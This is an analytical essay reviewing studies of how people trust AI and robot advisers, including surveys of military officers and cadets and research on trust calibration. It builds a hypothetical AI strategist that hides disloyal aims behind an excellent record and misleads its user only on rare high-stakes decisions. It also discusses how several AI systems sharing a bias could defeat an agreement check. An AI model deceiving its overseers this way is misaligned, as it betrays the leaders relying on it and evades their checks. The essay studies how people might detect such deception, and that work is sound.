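The students' opinions followed what the system did, and how much they had trusted AI beforehand predicted neither their first ratings nor how the ratings changed. This is weak evidence of good judgement, because a team rated the system as more helpful in the sessions when the system wrote more. A planning system could easily meet that standard, since it can produce a long and confident briefing in seconds.

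People can also judge skill and good intent by different behaviour. Miyauchi, Groß and Chen (2026), in *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, showed 90 people simulations of ten small robots searching for a target. When robots that had found it spent longer passing on its location to the others, viewers rated the group as warmer, though no more competent. When the robots spread out more widely, viewers rated them as more competent but not reliably warmer. The viewers seem to have used the right cue for each trait, since sharing information with teammates is reasonable evidence of a cooperative nature, and covering more ground of a good search method.

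The viewers then chose mostly on impressions. Their ratings of warmth and competence predicted which group they wanted as teammates six to eight times as strongly as the robots' task times did. This comparison exaggerates the difference because each viewer gave the ratings and the preference together. But a leader choosing between two AI strategists would also record her impressions and her preference at about the same time.

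### A robot's advice in a moral dilemma

Before chatbots were common, researchers asked whether people trust a robot's morals as much as its abilities. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, told participants a story about a repairman in a coal mine. A train with four miners aboard has lost its brakes, and he can let it crash or divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. He asks his assistant for advice. The assistant is a person in one version and a robot in the other.

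Participants rated the assistant from 0 to 7 on how capable and reliable it was (capacity trust) and on how ethical and sincere it was (moral trust). Overall, the robot and the human stranger got about the same capacity trust, but the robot averaged 3.66 on moral trust and the human 4.55. These participants did not assume that a capable machine must also be good.

Assistants who recommended diverting the train got more moral trust than those who recommended leaving it alone (4.41 to 3.80), and more capacity trust (4.91 to 4.03). It makes sense that people who agreed with the recommendation would see the assistant as more ethical, but agreeing with a moral judgement is a less obvious reason to see it as more capable, especially by a wider margin. One favourable impression may have raised both ratings, though participants could also reasonably have seen knowing what to do in a dilemma as a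 kind of skill.

The experiment has a large gap because Starr and colleagues excluded the 39% of people in the robot version who said that a robot can't sensibly be blamed for anything. That was necessary for studying blame, but these are the people most likely to treat an adviser as equipment. The results therefore show how the remaining participants divide their trust between a machine's skill and its morals, but not how many leaders would belong to each group.

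### Clumsy robots and selfish robots

All the experiments described so far concern the credit that people give a system for doing well. If people judge machines as they judge each other, they should also punish a dishonest act much more heavily than a mistake that does the same damage. Khavas, Perkins and colleagues (2021), in *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot*, designed a game to test this. A person and a robot search an area separately for hidden targets, which affect the score as follows:

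| What the robot collects | Team's score | Robot's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Gold star | +100 | 0 |
| Red circle | −100 | 0 |
| Pink triangle | −100 | +100 |

In one version the robot sometimes picks up red circles, which looks like incompetence. In the other it picks up pink triangles in the same rounds, which looks like selfishness. The team loses the same amount in both versions, and the only difference is that the robot gains by picking up the triangles.

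After each round, the player decides whether to add the robot's score to the team's or discard it, and only then sees what the robot collected. The decision therefore reflects what the player expects of the robot. It measures reliance, and the researchers ask about trust separately, as Mayer and colleagues recommended.

Even a player who cared only about the team's score would have a reason to treat the two robots differently. The robot that collects red circles may be having trouble with its sensors and could improve, while the robot that collects pink triangles benefits from doing so and will presumably continue. A bigger loss of trust in the selfish robot could therefore reflect a sound prediction about the next round as well as resentment.

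About 100 people played the game online for $4 each. *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (Trivedi, Khavas and Robinette, 2022) reports that players reacted differently to the performance failure and the moral failure, and that, on preliminary results, the moral failure had a significant effect on their trust. It gives no figures, so the size of the difference is unknown. The researchers planned to repeat the game with another 100 or so people in a simulated office, replacing the red circles with fires and the pink triangles with a "life potion", because online players had to remember what each shape did. This is also a reason for some caution about the online result, since a player who forgot what a pink triangle was for could not have recognized the moral failure.

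Khavas and colleagues also cite a 2018 Naval Postgraduate School report in which T. Clark divided failures of automated systems into those of competence and those of integrity, and concluded that failures of integrity reduce trust more. Together, these findings modestly support the view that people apply the asymmetry between skill and character to machines.

The results screen in this game shows the player which targets the robot collected and what it gained from them. A minister whose adviser had betrayed her would not have this information, and she could easily misread what it had done. Trivedi and colleagues planned a version closer to her situation, in which the robot talks to the player during the search and deliberately misleads them.

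### Forty successes and a question about motives

None of these experiments showed people a system with a long record of success on important matters and then asked whose interests they thought it served. Kadambi and colleagues varied competence but asked only about warmth, after two exchanges. Mao and colleagues asked about benevolence, but after people had seen an assistant with no record just once. Nixon and colleagues ran the longest experiment, with five weekly sessions, and asked whether the system was helpful. Only Khavas and colleagues gave a robot interests of its own, and they were studying how it loses people's trust. The largest prize that depended on a machine's judgement was fifty pence, in the experiment by Han and colleagues.

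It is hard to predict how a long record would affect people's judgments. The ratings in Kadambi and colleagues' study levelled off, which suggests that people give most of the credit early, so forty successes might add little more than five. The students' ratings of Alex Ivy followed its latest behaviour, which could mean that a leader's opinion of her system is never as settled as it looks. But the minister has risked far more on her system than any of these participants did, and after forty such risks she may not want to think she was lucky. High stakes could also make her more careful than an undergraduate discussing biology with a chatbot.

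Researchers could fairly easily test whether people mistake an AI adviser's competence for benevolence. They could give each participant an adviser for forty decisions with real money at stake, and randomly set its advice to be right 95% or 60% of the time. The adviser would never have anything to gain from bad advice, so its record would be no evidence of its motives. At different points, the researchers would ask participants how skilled the adviser is and whose interests it serves. A halo effect should raise the more accurate adviser's ratings on both questions, while the asymmetry between skill and character should raise only its skill ratings.

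The last decision would be a large one, and the adviser's maker would profit if the participant chose badly. The researchers would record how much each participant risked on the advice. They would have to tell participants plainly about the maker's interest, or the test would measure only whether people had noticed it.

A question about whose interests an adviser serves may prompt people to consider its motives for the first time, so the timing of the question matters. Mao and colleagues' participants may have had no view of the assistant's benevolence until they read the statement on the form, which would explain an average so close to the midpoint. The experiment would therefore need a group that makes the final decision without ever answering a question about motives. That group would best represent the minister, since her staff have spent eighteen months reporting to her on whether the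 system was right. The experiment could still use volunteers, though their judgement may differ from that of people trained to command. Studies of officers and cadets are a better guide to that difference.

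## What studies of military officers measure

The main experiments with officers and cadets measure whether participants expect a machine to work and whether they take its advice. They don't test whether officers are quicker than students or online volunteers to ask whose interests an AI strategist serves. Officers might be, because they spend their careers assessing subordinates and armies check people's loyalties before giving them secrets.

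### Nine features of an imaginary technology

Paul Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, reports a survey he ran in October 2023 at the US Army War College, where he teaches, and at the Naval War College. The US military will draw its generals and admirals from the officers who study at these colleges. Most respondents were between 36 and 55. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, counts nearly 100 good responses and concedes that they don't represent the US military.

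He ran a conjoint experiment, a technique market researchers use to find out which features of a product matter to buyers. If you ask people directly, they may not know, or may give whatever answer sounds respectable. So the researcher shows them whole products with the features combined at random, and works out from their ratings how much each feature counted.

Each officer imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts "a new AI-enabled military technology" against an enemy of similar strength, and then read nine descriptions of such a technology. The descriptions varied in nine ways:

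- whether it worked on the ground, in the air or in space
- its purpose, such as strikes, intelligence collection or protecting troops
- its precision
- how far it ran without human control
- how many civilians died
- how many US soldiers it saved
- how much it contributed to the mission
- who regulated it
- which other country used it

Officers rated their trust in each technology from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

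Because the features vary at random, descriptions with maximum precision are otherwise much like those with moderate precision. The officers gave the maximum-precision descriptions an average of .70 and the moderate-precision ones .59, so the extra precision raised the average by .11. The table lists the main effects.

| Change in the description | Change in trust (scale from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Civilian deaths, from the lowest number to the highest | −.31 |
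| Precision, from moderate to maximum | +.11 |
| Regulation, from none to international | +.09 |
| Autonomy, from partial human control to none | −.09 |
| Purpose, from strikes to intelligence collection | +.07 |
| Contribution to the mission, from medium to high | +.05 |

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, .31, which is about one and a quarter points on the original five-point scale. Even so, trust in the deadliest technologies averaged .47, just below neutral. The officers were especially wary of full autonomy in strikes. Their trust depended little on whether the technology worked on land, in the air or in space, or on which other countries had it. A high contribution to the mission, the closest thing in the survey to the minister's forty good results, raised trust only slightly.

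### Trust as expected performance

Lushenko defines trust in a technology as a decision to use it because the user perceives that it will "reliably perform as expected". This trust depends on vulnerability and expected performance "rather than perceptions of legitimacy or rightful conduct". Mayer and colleagues also put vulnerability at the centre of trust, but they count benevolence and integrity among the reasons people accept being vulnerable. Lushenko's definition covers little more than confidence in performance, so his results can't show whether officers separate a machine's skill from its intentions.

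He has sensible reasons for defining trust this way. An experiment can measure trust in this sense, and the definition fits earlier research on how people come to trust new technologies, resembles the one the Pentagon adopted in 2022, and allows trust to vary with the situation. The obvious alternatives were worse, because governments and scholars use phrases such as "meaningful human control" loosely and don't agree on how to measure them. Questions about benevolence would also make little sense for several of the technologies in the survey, such as communications relays.

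But the officers may not have kept to his definition. If a technology kills 200 civilians, it may have aimed badly, a failure of ability, or it may have aimed well and disregarded civilians, a failure of integrity. An officer would have good reason to rate it lower in either case, and had only one scale for doing so. The effect of international regulation also seems to reflect a concern with conduct. One officer wanted international oversight to make sure the technology complied with international law, which has little to do with whether it works. He was presumably worried about the people using it, though, rather than any aims of its own.

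The technology in the scenario also doesn't match the "strategic-level decision-making" that interests Lushenko. He argues that officers probably apply the same considerations at every level of war, since their job is to connect tactics to strategy. That may be right for precision and oversight, but it is less convincing for motives, because a drone has few opportunities to slant its advice, while an AI strategist has one every time it advises a minister. He suggests that researchers who disagree with him about the levels of war could add scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

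A month later Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, who train as officers while at university. They trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccuracy, especially from a technology that contributed a lot to the mission. Younger people may therefore be more willing to overlook a machine's methods if it is effective.

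In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko says that senior officers have learned to support capabilities they don't trust, because the top brass describe them as game-changing. If so, an army could adopt an AI strategist and follow its advice for years without its officers ever deciding that it deserved their trust. Henschke, a philosopher, adds that a survey of how much people trust a system can't settle whether the system deserves that trust.

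### Cadets and aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured what people did rather than how much they said they trusted a technology. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets had to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden.

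In most rounds the cadet gave an answer and then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either having had "extensive testing and training" or still undergoing it. They randomized whether the advice was right. The cadet could then keep or change her answer.

Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had some university education and had taken the same test in 2022. In their summary statistics, the cadets changed their answers in 14% of the rounds where they could, and the comparison group in 23%. Their breakdown by type of adviser gives lower rates, 6.5% and 11.6%, and they don't explain why these rates are lower. By either measure, the cadets switched about 40% less often.

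The cadets switched 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been through extensive testing and 4.6% when told it hadn't, whereas the public switched about equally often in both cases. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference to either group. This is how one would want officers to treat evidence of ability, but the testing covered only how well the adviser recognised aeroplanes.

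Kahn and colleagues then tested for automation bias, meaning excessive reliance on a machine's output, by counting the easier rounds in which people switched to the algorithm's wrong answer even though they could see the evidence for the right one. The cadets did this in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%. Those figures seem to include rounds in which the algorithm was right, where this mistake was impossible. In a model that includes only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as age and practice scores, the rates are 8.3% and 18.2%.

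The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which here means rejecting correct advice from the algorithm. The cadets did so in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. These rates are probably so high because of how the rounds were counted. The cadets' figure covers 516 rounds, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets played five easier rounds each, 44% of them with AI advice, or about 519). So the 44.4% seems to include rounds in which the cadet was already right and the algorithm agreed with her. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

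The West Point cadets did well on automation bias, and Kahn and colleagues think their training is the likely reason, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets knew much more about AI than the public did. But in the model of who followed wrong advice, neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores made a reliable difference. Only being at West Point did, which could reflect the training, the sort of person who applies, or the three years between the two tests. The public sample also averaged 52% in the practice rounds, about what guessing would produce, and people who can't tell the aircraft apart have a decent reason to defer to anyone who claims to be able to.

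Knowledge did matter in the larger survey from which the 702 came. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the test to 9,000 adults in nine countries and scored their background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answers on an algorithm's advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a middling background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. The differences are modest and come from comparing different people, so they don't show that any one person's deference rises and then falls as their background grows. Still, a leader who has had a few briefings on AI might be more inclined to defer to it than one who has had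 none.

This research measures reliance on an adviser that had no interests of its own and made random mistakes. In a war, an adviser who calls a hostile aircraft friendly could be mistaken or working for the enemy, and a cadet who checks the wings will catch the misidentification in both cases. The minister can't check the border plan that way. Her situation is more like the harder rounds, in which one feature of the aircraft was completely hidden. Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out of their measure of automation bias because nobody could have verified the answer.

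The questionnaire item closest to a question about intentions was the statement "I find artificial intelligence sinister". Cadets disagreed with it by a margin of 33 percentage points, while the public agreed by a margin of 7. Yet the cadets worried more than the public that AI is dangerous, and they tended to deny that it is more accurate than people, which the public tended to accept. So the cadets seem to have worried more about error than malice, which is reasonable for software that identifies aircraft. If they keep this habit when they advise ministers, they may examine an AI strategist's accuracy carefully and hardly think about its aims.

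### Trusting a plan nobody understands

Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, propose a way for commanders to trust AI advice that they can't check. Andrew Hill teaches at the US Army War College, and Dustin Blair is an officer at US Army Cyber Command. They expect advanced AI systems to devise strategies that no person would have found, and the most original strategies to be the hardest to understand. Their example is a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be pivotal.

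The system could explain its plan, but Hill and Blair don't think this would help much. The explanation might have little to do with how the system reached the plan. Commanders at war wouldn't have time to check it, and those who insisted on understanding everything might lose to an enemy who didn't. Hill and Blair therefore think commanders should base their trust on results and on whether several independently built systems agree.

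Much of this is a forecast. Unlike war, Go has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, and the DASH trials tested whether software could produce workable plans quickly, not whether it could outthink a general. They are right not to rely on explanations, but what they rely on instead is a problem.

Hill and Blair open their article with their main historical example, Ulysses Grant's 1863 campaign against Vicksburg, a Confederate fortress on the Mississippi. Grant proposed to leave his supply line behind, march between two enemy forces and attack the city from the rear. His subordinate William Sherman thought an enemy would gladly spend a year manoeuvring to get Grant into such a position, but he did his part anyway, and Vicksburg fell. Hill and Blair return to the story in their last paragraph, where they write that the military has long understood that "trust is earned through results".

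Sherman can't have relied only on Grant's results. He had to decide whether to go along before Grant won at Vicksburg, and Grant's earlier record was mixed. Grant had captured Fort Donelson, but the Confederates had surprised him at Shiloh and his previous attempts on Vicksburg had failed. Sherman was also under orders, so he could have marched without trusting Grant at all.

More importantly, Sherman had good grounds, apart from Grant's victories, for trusting his loyalty. In 1861 American officers had to choose a side, and many West Point graduates, including Robert E. Lee, chose the Confederacy. Grant had left the army years before and had married into a slaveholding family, but he volunteered for the Union, which a Confederate sympathiser would have been unlikely to do. Sherman had also served under him for about a year, and Grant was going to share the dangers of the march. Hill and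 Blair summarise all of this by saying that Sherman "knew and trusted his superior", and their example depends mostly on that claim.

They carry it because of what the plan looked like. Marching an army away from its supplies and in between two enemy forces is just what a traitor would recommend. Sherman could think that the plan was brilliant or that it was a blunder, but he had no reason to think that it was treason. (I doubt it crossed his mind, though that is conjecture.) 

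The minister has to consider all three possibilities when her system proposes something strange, because nothing she knows about it rules out the third.

### What agreement can catch

Hill and Blair's other safeguard comes from the artillery, where a mission goes ahead only if separate calculations of the firing data match. A commander would receive a plan only if several AI systems, perhaps with different algorithms or training data, had produced much the same one. If they disagreed, people would investigate.

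Acting only when several systems agree works well against independent errors. Suppose there are two possible plans for the border, one good and one bad, and each of three systems independently picks the bad one 10% of the time. All three will pick it together only once in a thousand cases, so a minister who acts only when they agree has almost eliminated the risk of a simple mistake.

Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that the three systems share an aim, such as favouring the hostile neighbour, that makes them all pick the bad plan. If she consults one system, the chance of a bad plan is 14.5%. If she consults all three and they agree, it is still about 7%, almost entirely because of the possible shared aim. Their agreement also raises the chance that they share an aim from 5% to 6.7%, because systems with a shared aim always agree here, while systems that make independent mistakes sometimes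 disagree. If she consulted ten systems and they all agreed, that chance would be 13%.

Hill and Blair specify that different developers should build the systems, which helps. But developers learn from one another's methods, train their models on much of the same human writing and may sell to the same ministry, so their systems could still share biases. The systems would probably also read the same intelligence reports, so an enemy who planted false ones could fool them all, and their agreement would not be evidence that the reports were true.

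Disagreement between systems is more useful for judging motives. If two systems recommend the manufacturer's drones and a third doesn't, somebody should look into it. This check is strongest when the advisers' biases would probably oppose each other, for instance if their makers are competitors. Hill and Blair's comparison with adjusting fire, in which gunners expect to miss at first and correct their aim, is less helpful here because gunners can see where each shell lands and fire again, while the minister moves her brigades only once.

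### How command might change the inference

Armies care a great deal about results, which could strengthen the inference from skill to good intentions. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. So a good record makes people check less carefully, but the studies didn't test whether it also makes officers think better of a machine's motives. Commanders who have seen good plans fail and bad ones succeed might be less impressed by results than most people, but the studies didn't test that either.

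Time pressure can raise or lower reliance on AI advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, participants had less to see and less time to see it, and they took the algorithm's advice about 3.5 percentage points more often. Because both conditions changed at once, time may have had little to do with the increase. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes, under extreme stress, rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian before shooting it down in 1988. Hill and Blair mention a simulated Taiwan crisis in which leaders decided more slowly because they questioned the AI's logic. A minister with four hours would probably skip the question of motives because it is harder than the question of fuel, but this is a guess. Lushenko notes that his survey didn't reproduce the lost sleep and anxiety of a crisis.

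Leaders ought to be more careful when they are personally accountable. One of Lushenko's officers said that for strike systems "without a human to hold accountable" he wanted precision above 95%. Officers who thought Congress should approve the military's use of AI trusted it more, by .14 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the evidence for this was weak (p < .10). Lushenko suggests that approval from politicians may protect commanders from blame. If that is the reason, the officers' higher trust reflects their own safety and not anything about the machine. The philosopher Robert Sparrow remarks in the podcast with Lushenko and colleagues that machines are "not going to be put on trial for war crimes", so the adviser itself can't be held accountable.

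The habit of vetting people for loyalty could do the most to weaken the inference from competence to benevolence, but this is only conjecture. An officer who would never let a brilliant foreigner into the planning staff without a background check might well want a similar check on a brilliant machine. But he might also think of the machine as equipment, as the cadets' answers about error and malice faintly suggest, and armies test equipment to find out whether it works. The security staff might then investigate everyone who built and installed the minister's system, and the engineers might confirm that it plans superbly, while nobody is responsible for finding out what it is trying to achieve.

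## What trust calibration research corrects

Engineers have worried about misplaced trust in machines since the 1980s. The usual remedy is trust calibration, which means matching trust to what a system deserves. Calibration methods could give the minister a fairly accurate view of how well her AI strategist plans. They are much less useful for finding out whose goals the plans serve, and might even lead her to think better of its motives than she does now.

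Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people rely on machines. The review describes two kinds of failure. In misuse, people rely on a machine when they shouldn't. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In disuse, people reject a machine that would have helped them, as some operators in paper mills did with automated controllers.

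### What people base their trust on

Lee and See define trust much as Mayer and colleagues do, as the attitude that another party will help you achieve your goals when you are uncertain and vulnerable. They sort the information behind this attitude into three bases and match each to a quality in Mayer and colleagues' model.

| Basis of trust | What the operator needs to know | Matching quality in people | The minister's version |
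|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the system does, and how reliably | Ability | How often its plans have worked |
| Process | How it works, and whether its methods suit the situation | Integrity | How it settled on moving two brigades |
| Purpose | Why its designers built it, and whether this use fits their intent | Benevolence | Whose interests the move serves |

Process corresponds only loosely to integrity. A person of integrity keeps to principles that you accept, whereas a controller's process is sound if its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals. By that standard, a system that cheats to get a good result could have a sound process.

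The match between purpose and benevolence is more problematic. Lee and See say that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers, which was a sensible view of the autopilots and factory controllers of the time. If you know that engineers built an autopilot to hold a course, you know all you need to about its motives. An AI strategist is harder to judge because its aims may differ from its designers' aims, which may in turn differ from the leader's. A developer's statement of purpose may not reveal either difference.

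Such statements still influence people. Trust between people often begins with predictability and only later becomes faith in the other person's motives, and the researcher Bonnie Muir expected trust in machines to develop the same way. But when she and Neville Moray gave operators a written description of what some automation was for, the operators had high faith in it from the beginning. A brochure may likewise have led the minister to trust her system's motives on the day it arrived.

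Lee and See also observe that people infer one basis of trust from another. Someone who watches a controller perform can guess at its methods, and someone who studies its methods can guess at what the designers wanted. They suggest that a design that makes these inferences easier would lead to more appropriate trust, but that is true only if the inferences are sound. An operator can safely conclude that engineers meant a boiler controller to hold a steady temperature, but the minister can't safely reason the same way from her convoys.

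### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See judge trust by how well it matches the system's true capabilities, and they describe three kinds of mismatch.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. A leader who expects a system to be right 90% of the time when it is right 60% of the time overtrusts it. Resolution is how finely her trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If one system is right 60% of the time and another 95%, and she expects 78% from the first and 80% from the second, her trust has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely her trust is tied to a particular part or aspect of the system. With high functional specificity, she trusts its fuel estimates more than its forecasts of enemy behaviour if the estimates are better. With high temporal specificity, her trust falls on the day an enemy starts jamming its sensors.

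Suppose the minister's system is right about 95% of convoy routes, 90% of fuel estimates and 70% of its forecasts of what the neighbour's army will do, and that she expects these rates. Across these tasks, her calibration, resolution and functional specificity are perfect.

Suppose the system could be either of two versions with these same rates. One has aims that favour her, and the other has aims that favour the neighbour. The second version is disloyal only on the one in a thousand matters that could win the neighbour a province, where it gives her a bad plan. On those matters the loyal version gives a good plan 80% of the time, which is the rate she expects.

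In a thousand matters, the disloyal version gives on average 0.8 fewer good plans than the loyal one. That lowers its success rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody would notice. There is only about a 4% chance that the two versions would have behaved differently on even one of her forty matters. Yet on the northern border, her trust is exactly right if she has the loyal version and 80 percentage points too high if she has the disloyal one.

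In Lee and See's terms, this is a failure of specificity, because she trusts the system's purpose on the strength of its performance. This stretches their term a little, since the two kinds of specificity they describe concern functions and moments. But their general definition covers any aspect of the trusted party, which surely includes its aims. Temporal specificity also matters, because an adviser like the enemy in Sobel's model changes its conduct when the stakes rise.

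There is some evidence that people find specificity difficult. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 studies that tried to calibrate people's trust. Two of them examined whether a failure in one part of a system affects trust in the rest. Holländer and colleagues found that when one subsystem failed, people trusted the whole system less. Walliser and colleagues found that one inaccurate system led people to check similar but independent systems more often and to trust them less. It would be a bigger step for trust to spread from skill to motives, but these results suggest that people's opinion of one part of a machine affects their opinion of the rest.

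### What researchers score

Researchers can't judge whether people trust a system appropriately until they have decided how much trust it deserves. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) collected definitions of appropriate trust from 65 papers, selected from 1,697. They define trust as appropriate when a person's belief about a system's trustworthiness equals its actual trustworthiness. This definition can include the system's aims, if someone can find out what they are.

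Many of the definitions they collected leave no such room. According to one, appropriate trust is the fraction of tasks on which people use a correct prediction from the system or don't use a wrong one. Suppose an AI system classifies ten images and gets seven right. A participant who accepts six of the seven correct answers and rejects two of the three wrong ones has trusted it appropriately on eight of the ten images.

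This is a good measure for classifying images, because the researcher has an answer key. Nobody has an answer key for the border plan on the day the minister must decide, and a plan that helps the neighbour might look like a success for months afterwards.

Mehrotra and colleagues also list some broader definitions. One requires a justified belief that the other party has "suitable dispositions", which could include its aims. The philosopher Annette Baier's account of reasonable trust comes closest to the minister's problem. It requires good grounds for confidence in the other party's good will, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. The reviewers list her account among older works for comparison, not among the 65 papers.

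Wischnewski and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed most often compared trust in a more reliable system with trust in a less reliable one, and called trust calibrated if people trusted the more reliable system more. They point out that people could rank two systems correctly and still overtrust both. Another 18 papers compared people's behaviour with an ideal. Jensen and colleagues, for example, asked participants to find dangerous vehicles in a set of images, either by checking the images themselves or by leaving them to an automated aid. Because the researchers knew the aid's reliability and the rewards for speed and accuracy, they could calculate how many images a participant should delegate. Delegating 18 might count as overtrust and delegating only 10 as undertrust.

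Neither method requires anyone to consider the system's purpose. Many of the questionnaires do cover it, and at least three studies used a scale by Mayer and colleagues. But Wischnewski and colleagues report that only a few researchers analysed trust in performance, process and purpose separately. In the two examples they discuss, by Fahim and colleagues and by Esterwood and Robert, the intervention or emotion under study affected the three differently, so a single average could hide what the minister needs to know.

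The review's inclusion criteria partly explain this pattern. A study had to define the system's ability and match people's trust to it, which would have excluded any experiment that dealt only with trust in a system's motives. Still, the criteria reflect what most of the field means by calibration.

The studies' conditions were also unlike those of a war room. None took place in the field. Of those run in laboratories, 29 explicitly recruited students and eight recruited experts. Most of the military tasks involved screening, and the review lists only one mission-planning task.

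### Four ways to correct trust

Researchers have tried many interventions, and the ministry could adopt any of the four main ones, which differ in what a user can learn from them.

| Intervention | What the user can learn | Basis of trust | Results in Wischnewski and colleagues' review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing confidence or accuracy | How likely the system is to be right | Performance | Often helpful, with exceptions |
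| Explanations | How the system reached its answer, if the explanation is true | Process | Mixed |
| Making users think before they accept advice | Where they and the system disagree | Performance, and occasionally purpose | Helpful, on little evidence |
| Training and feedback | How often the system turned out to be right | Performance | Mixed |

Showing users a system's confidence or accuracy can help calibrate their trust. A system that is right 80% of the time overall may be right 95% of the time on some cases and 55% on others. A user who can tell these cases apart can accept the advice on the first group and check the rest. McGuirl and Sarter found that continuously updated information worked better than one fixed figure. Okamura and Yamada showed a cue only when a participant seemed to be relying on the system too much or too little. Those participants did better than people who saw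 performance information all the time.

Cues meant to calibrate trust fail in fairly predictable cases. Ribeiro and colleagues found that displaying the probability of each answer didn't help people judge a system, and in another experiment unreliable cues led to overtrust. Some displays also gave people more work, which would matter to a minister short of time.

Rechkemmer and colleagues deliberately gave people a false accuracy figure for an AI system, but the participants soon disregarded it and relied on the results they saw. This is encouraging, but it depends on people seeing results that contradict the claim. If a developer falsely told the minister that its system served only her country, forty good results might never contradict that claim.

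A confidence display would not help with the drones either. A system that favours one manufacturer may correctly report 95% confidence that a plan using that manufacturer's drones will succeed, even though a cheaper plan would also succeed.

An explanation should let a user spot bad reasoning before it leads to a bad result, but studies conflict on whether explanations help. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found that explaining individual predictions did not improve trust calibration, while other researchers found that visual explanations did. In one experiment, explanations helped only when the system was unreliable, and Lai and Tan found that they helped less when the task was harder. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see more of a system's workings were worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to take in.

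Explanations are also the most likely of the four to change what people think of a system's motives. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) lists several ways in which researchers expect explanations to build trust, including by helping users understand the system as an agent with beliefs and goals. A minister who reads that the system recommends moving the brigades to protect the coast is told of a goal she shares, but her only evidence for that goal is the system's own text.

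*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jacovi and colleagues, distinguishes intrinsic trust, which rests on reasoning the user can observe, from extrinsic trust, which rests on the system's behaviour. The minister's trust after forty results is extrinsic. A convincing explanation could make it intrinsic, but only if it shows the reasoning that produced the plan.

They also treat trust as relative to a contract, meaning something specific that the person expects the system to uphold. Trust in a contract is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in the system's capacity to uphold the contract would change the trust. The minister's trust in the system's planning is warranted, because if somebody secretly made it a worse planner, its plans would start to fail and she would trust its planning less. Her trust in its loyalty is unwarranted,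 even if the system happens to be loyal. If somebody secretly made it favour the neighbour on matters involving a province, she would see no difference on convoys and would trust its loyalty as much as before.

Someone who sees a recommendation before forming a view can easily talk herself into it. Researchers therefore sometimes require people to give their own answer first or otherwise assess the system critically. Wischnewski and colleagues report that such a requirement improved calibration in an experiment on preparing meals.

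This method could occasionally tell a leader something about purpose. If the minister's staff wrote their own plan before reading the system's, they could keep a list of disagreements. Honest mistakes should produce disagreements in many directions, while a bias towards drones should repeatedly produce disagreements in favour of drones. But the staff would need plans good enough to compare, and they can't produce one for the border in four hours from thousands of reports.

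Committing to an answer doesn't make people immune to an AI's influence. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 participants about Harborview, an imaginary city facing worsening floods. Experts recommended setting aside a budget for the risks of a new flood barrier, and participants decided whether to approve the budget. They then talked to an AI assistant, which the researchers introduced as a chatbot familiar with the project, and decided again. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue against the experts, though it never told participants what to do.

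In every version of the experiment, most people who had approved the budget later rejected it. Having already committed themselves didn't stop the experts from changing their minds. They may have been responding to a fair argument, since the researchers designed the scenario so that neither side was correct. For the same reason, researchers can't use the usual measure to score their choices as appropriate or inappropriate. But like the minister, they took advice from a fluent system that was there to push them in one direction.

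Yazan and colleagues also found that people who rated their own AI literacy more highly trusted the assistant's competence less but relied on it more. This is a correlation with self-rated literacy, but it is a reason not to assume that a leader who has become more sceptical of a system's skill will follow it less.

**Training and feedback.** Practice with known answers lets people learn a system's strengths before they have to rely on it. Johnson and colleagues found that a training phase helped calibrate trust, and the West Point cadets' training may explain why they resisted wrong advice better than the public did. Leichtmann and colleagues found that teaching people how a system worked was less useful than giving them explanations. Feedback after the task improved calibration in some studies, but Lu and Sarter found no effect from feedback on either the user's performance or the system's.

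People also react unevenly to evidence of a system's reliability. In one study, participants whose system fell from perfect reliability to 80% thought it less reliable than did participants whose system was 80% reliable throughout. So a minister who had come to expect perfection might overreact to one honest mistake.

This sort of feedback shows people whether the system was right. The minister already has forty pieces of it, and one more would also be about accuracy.

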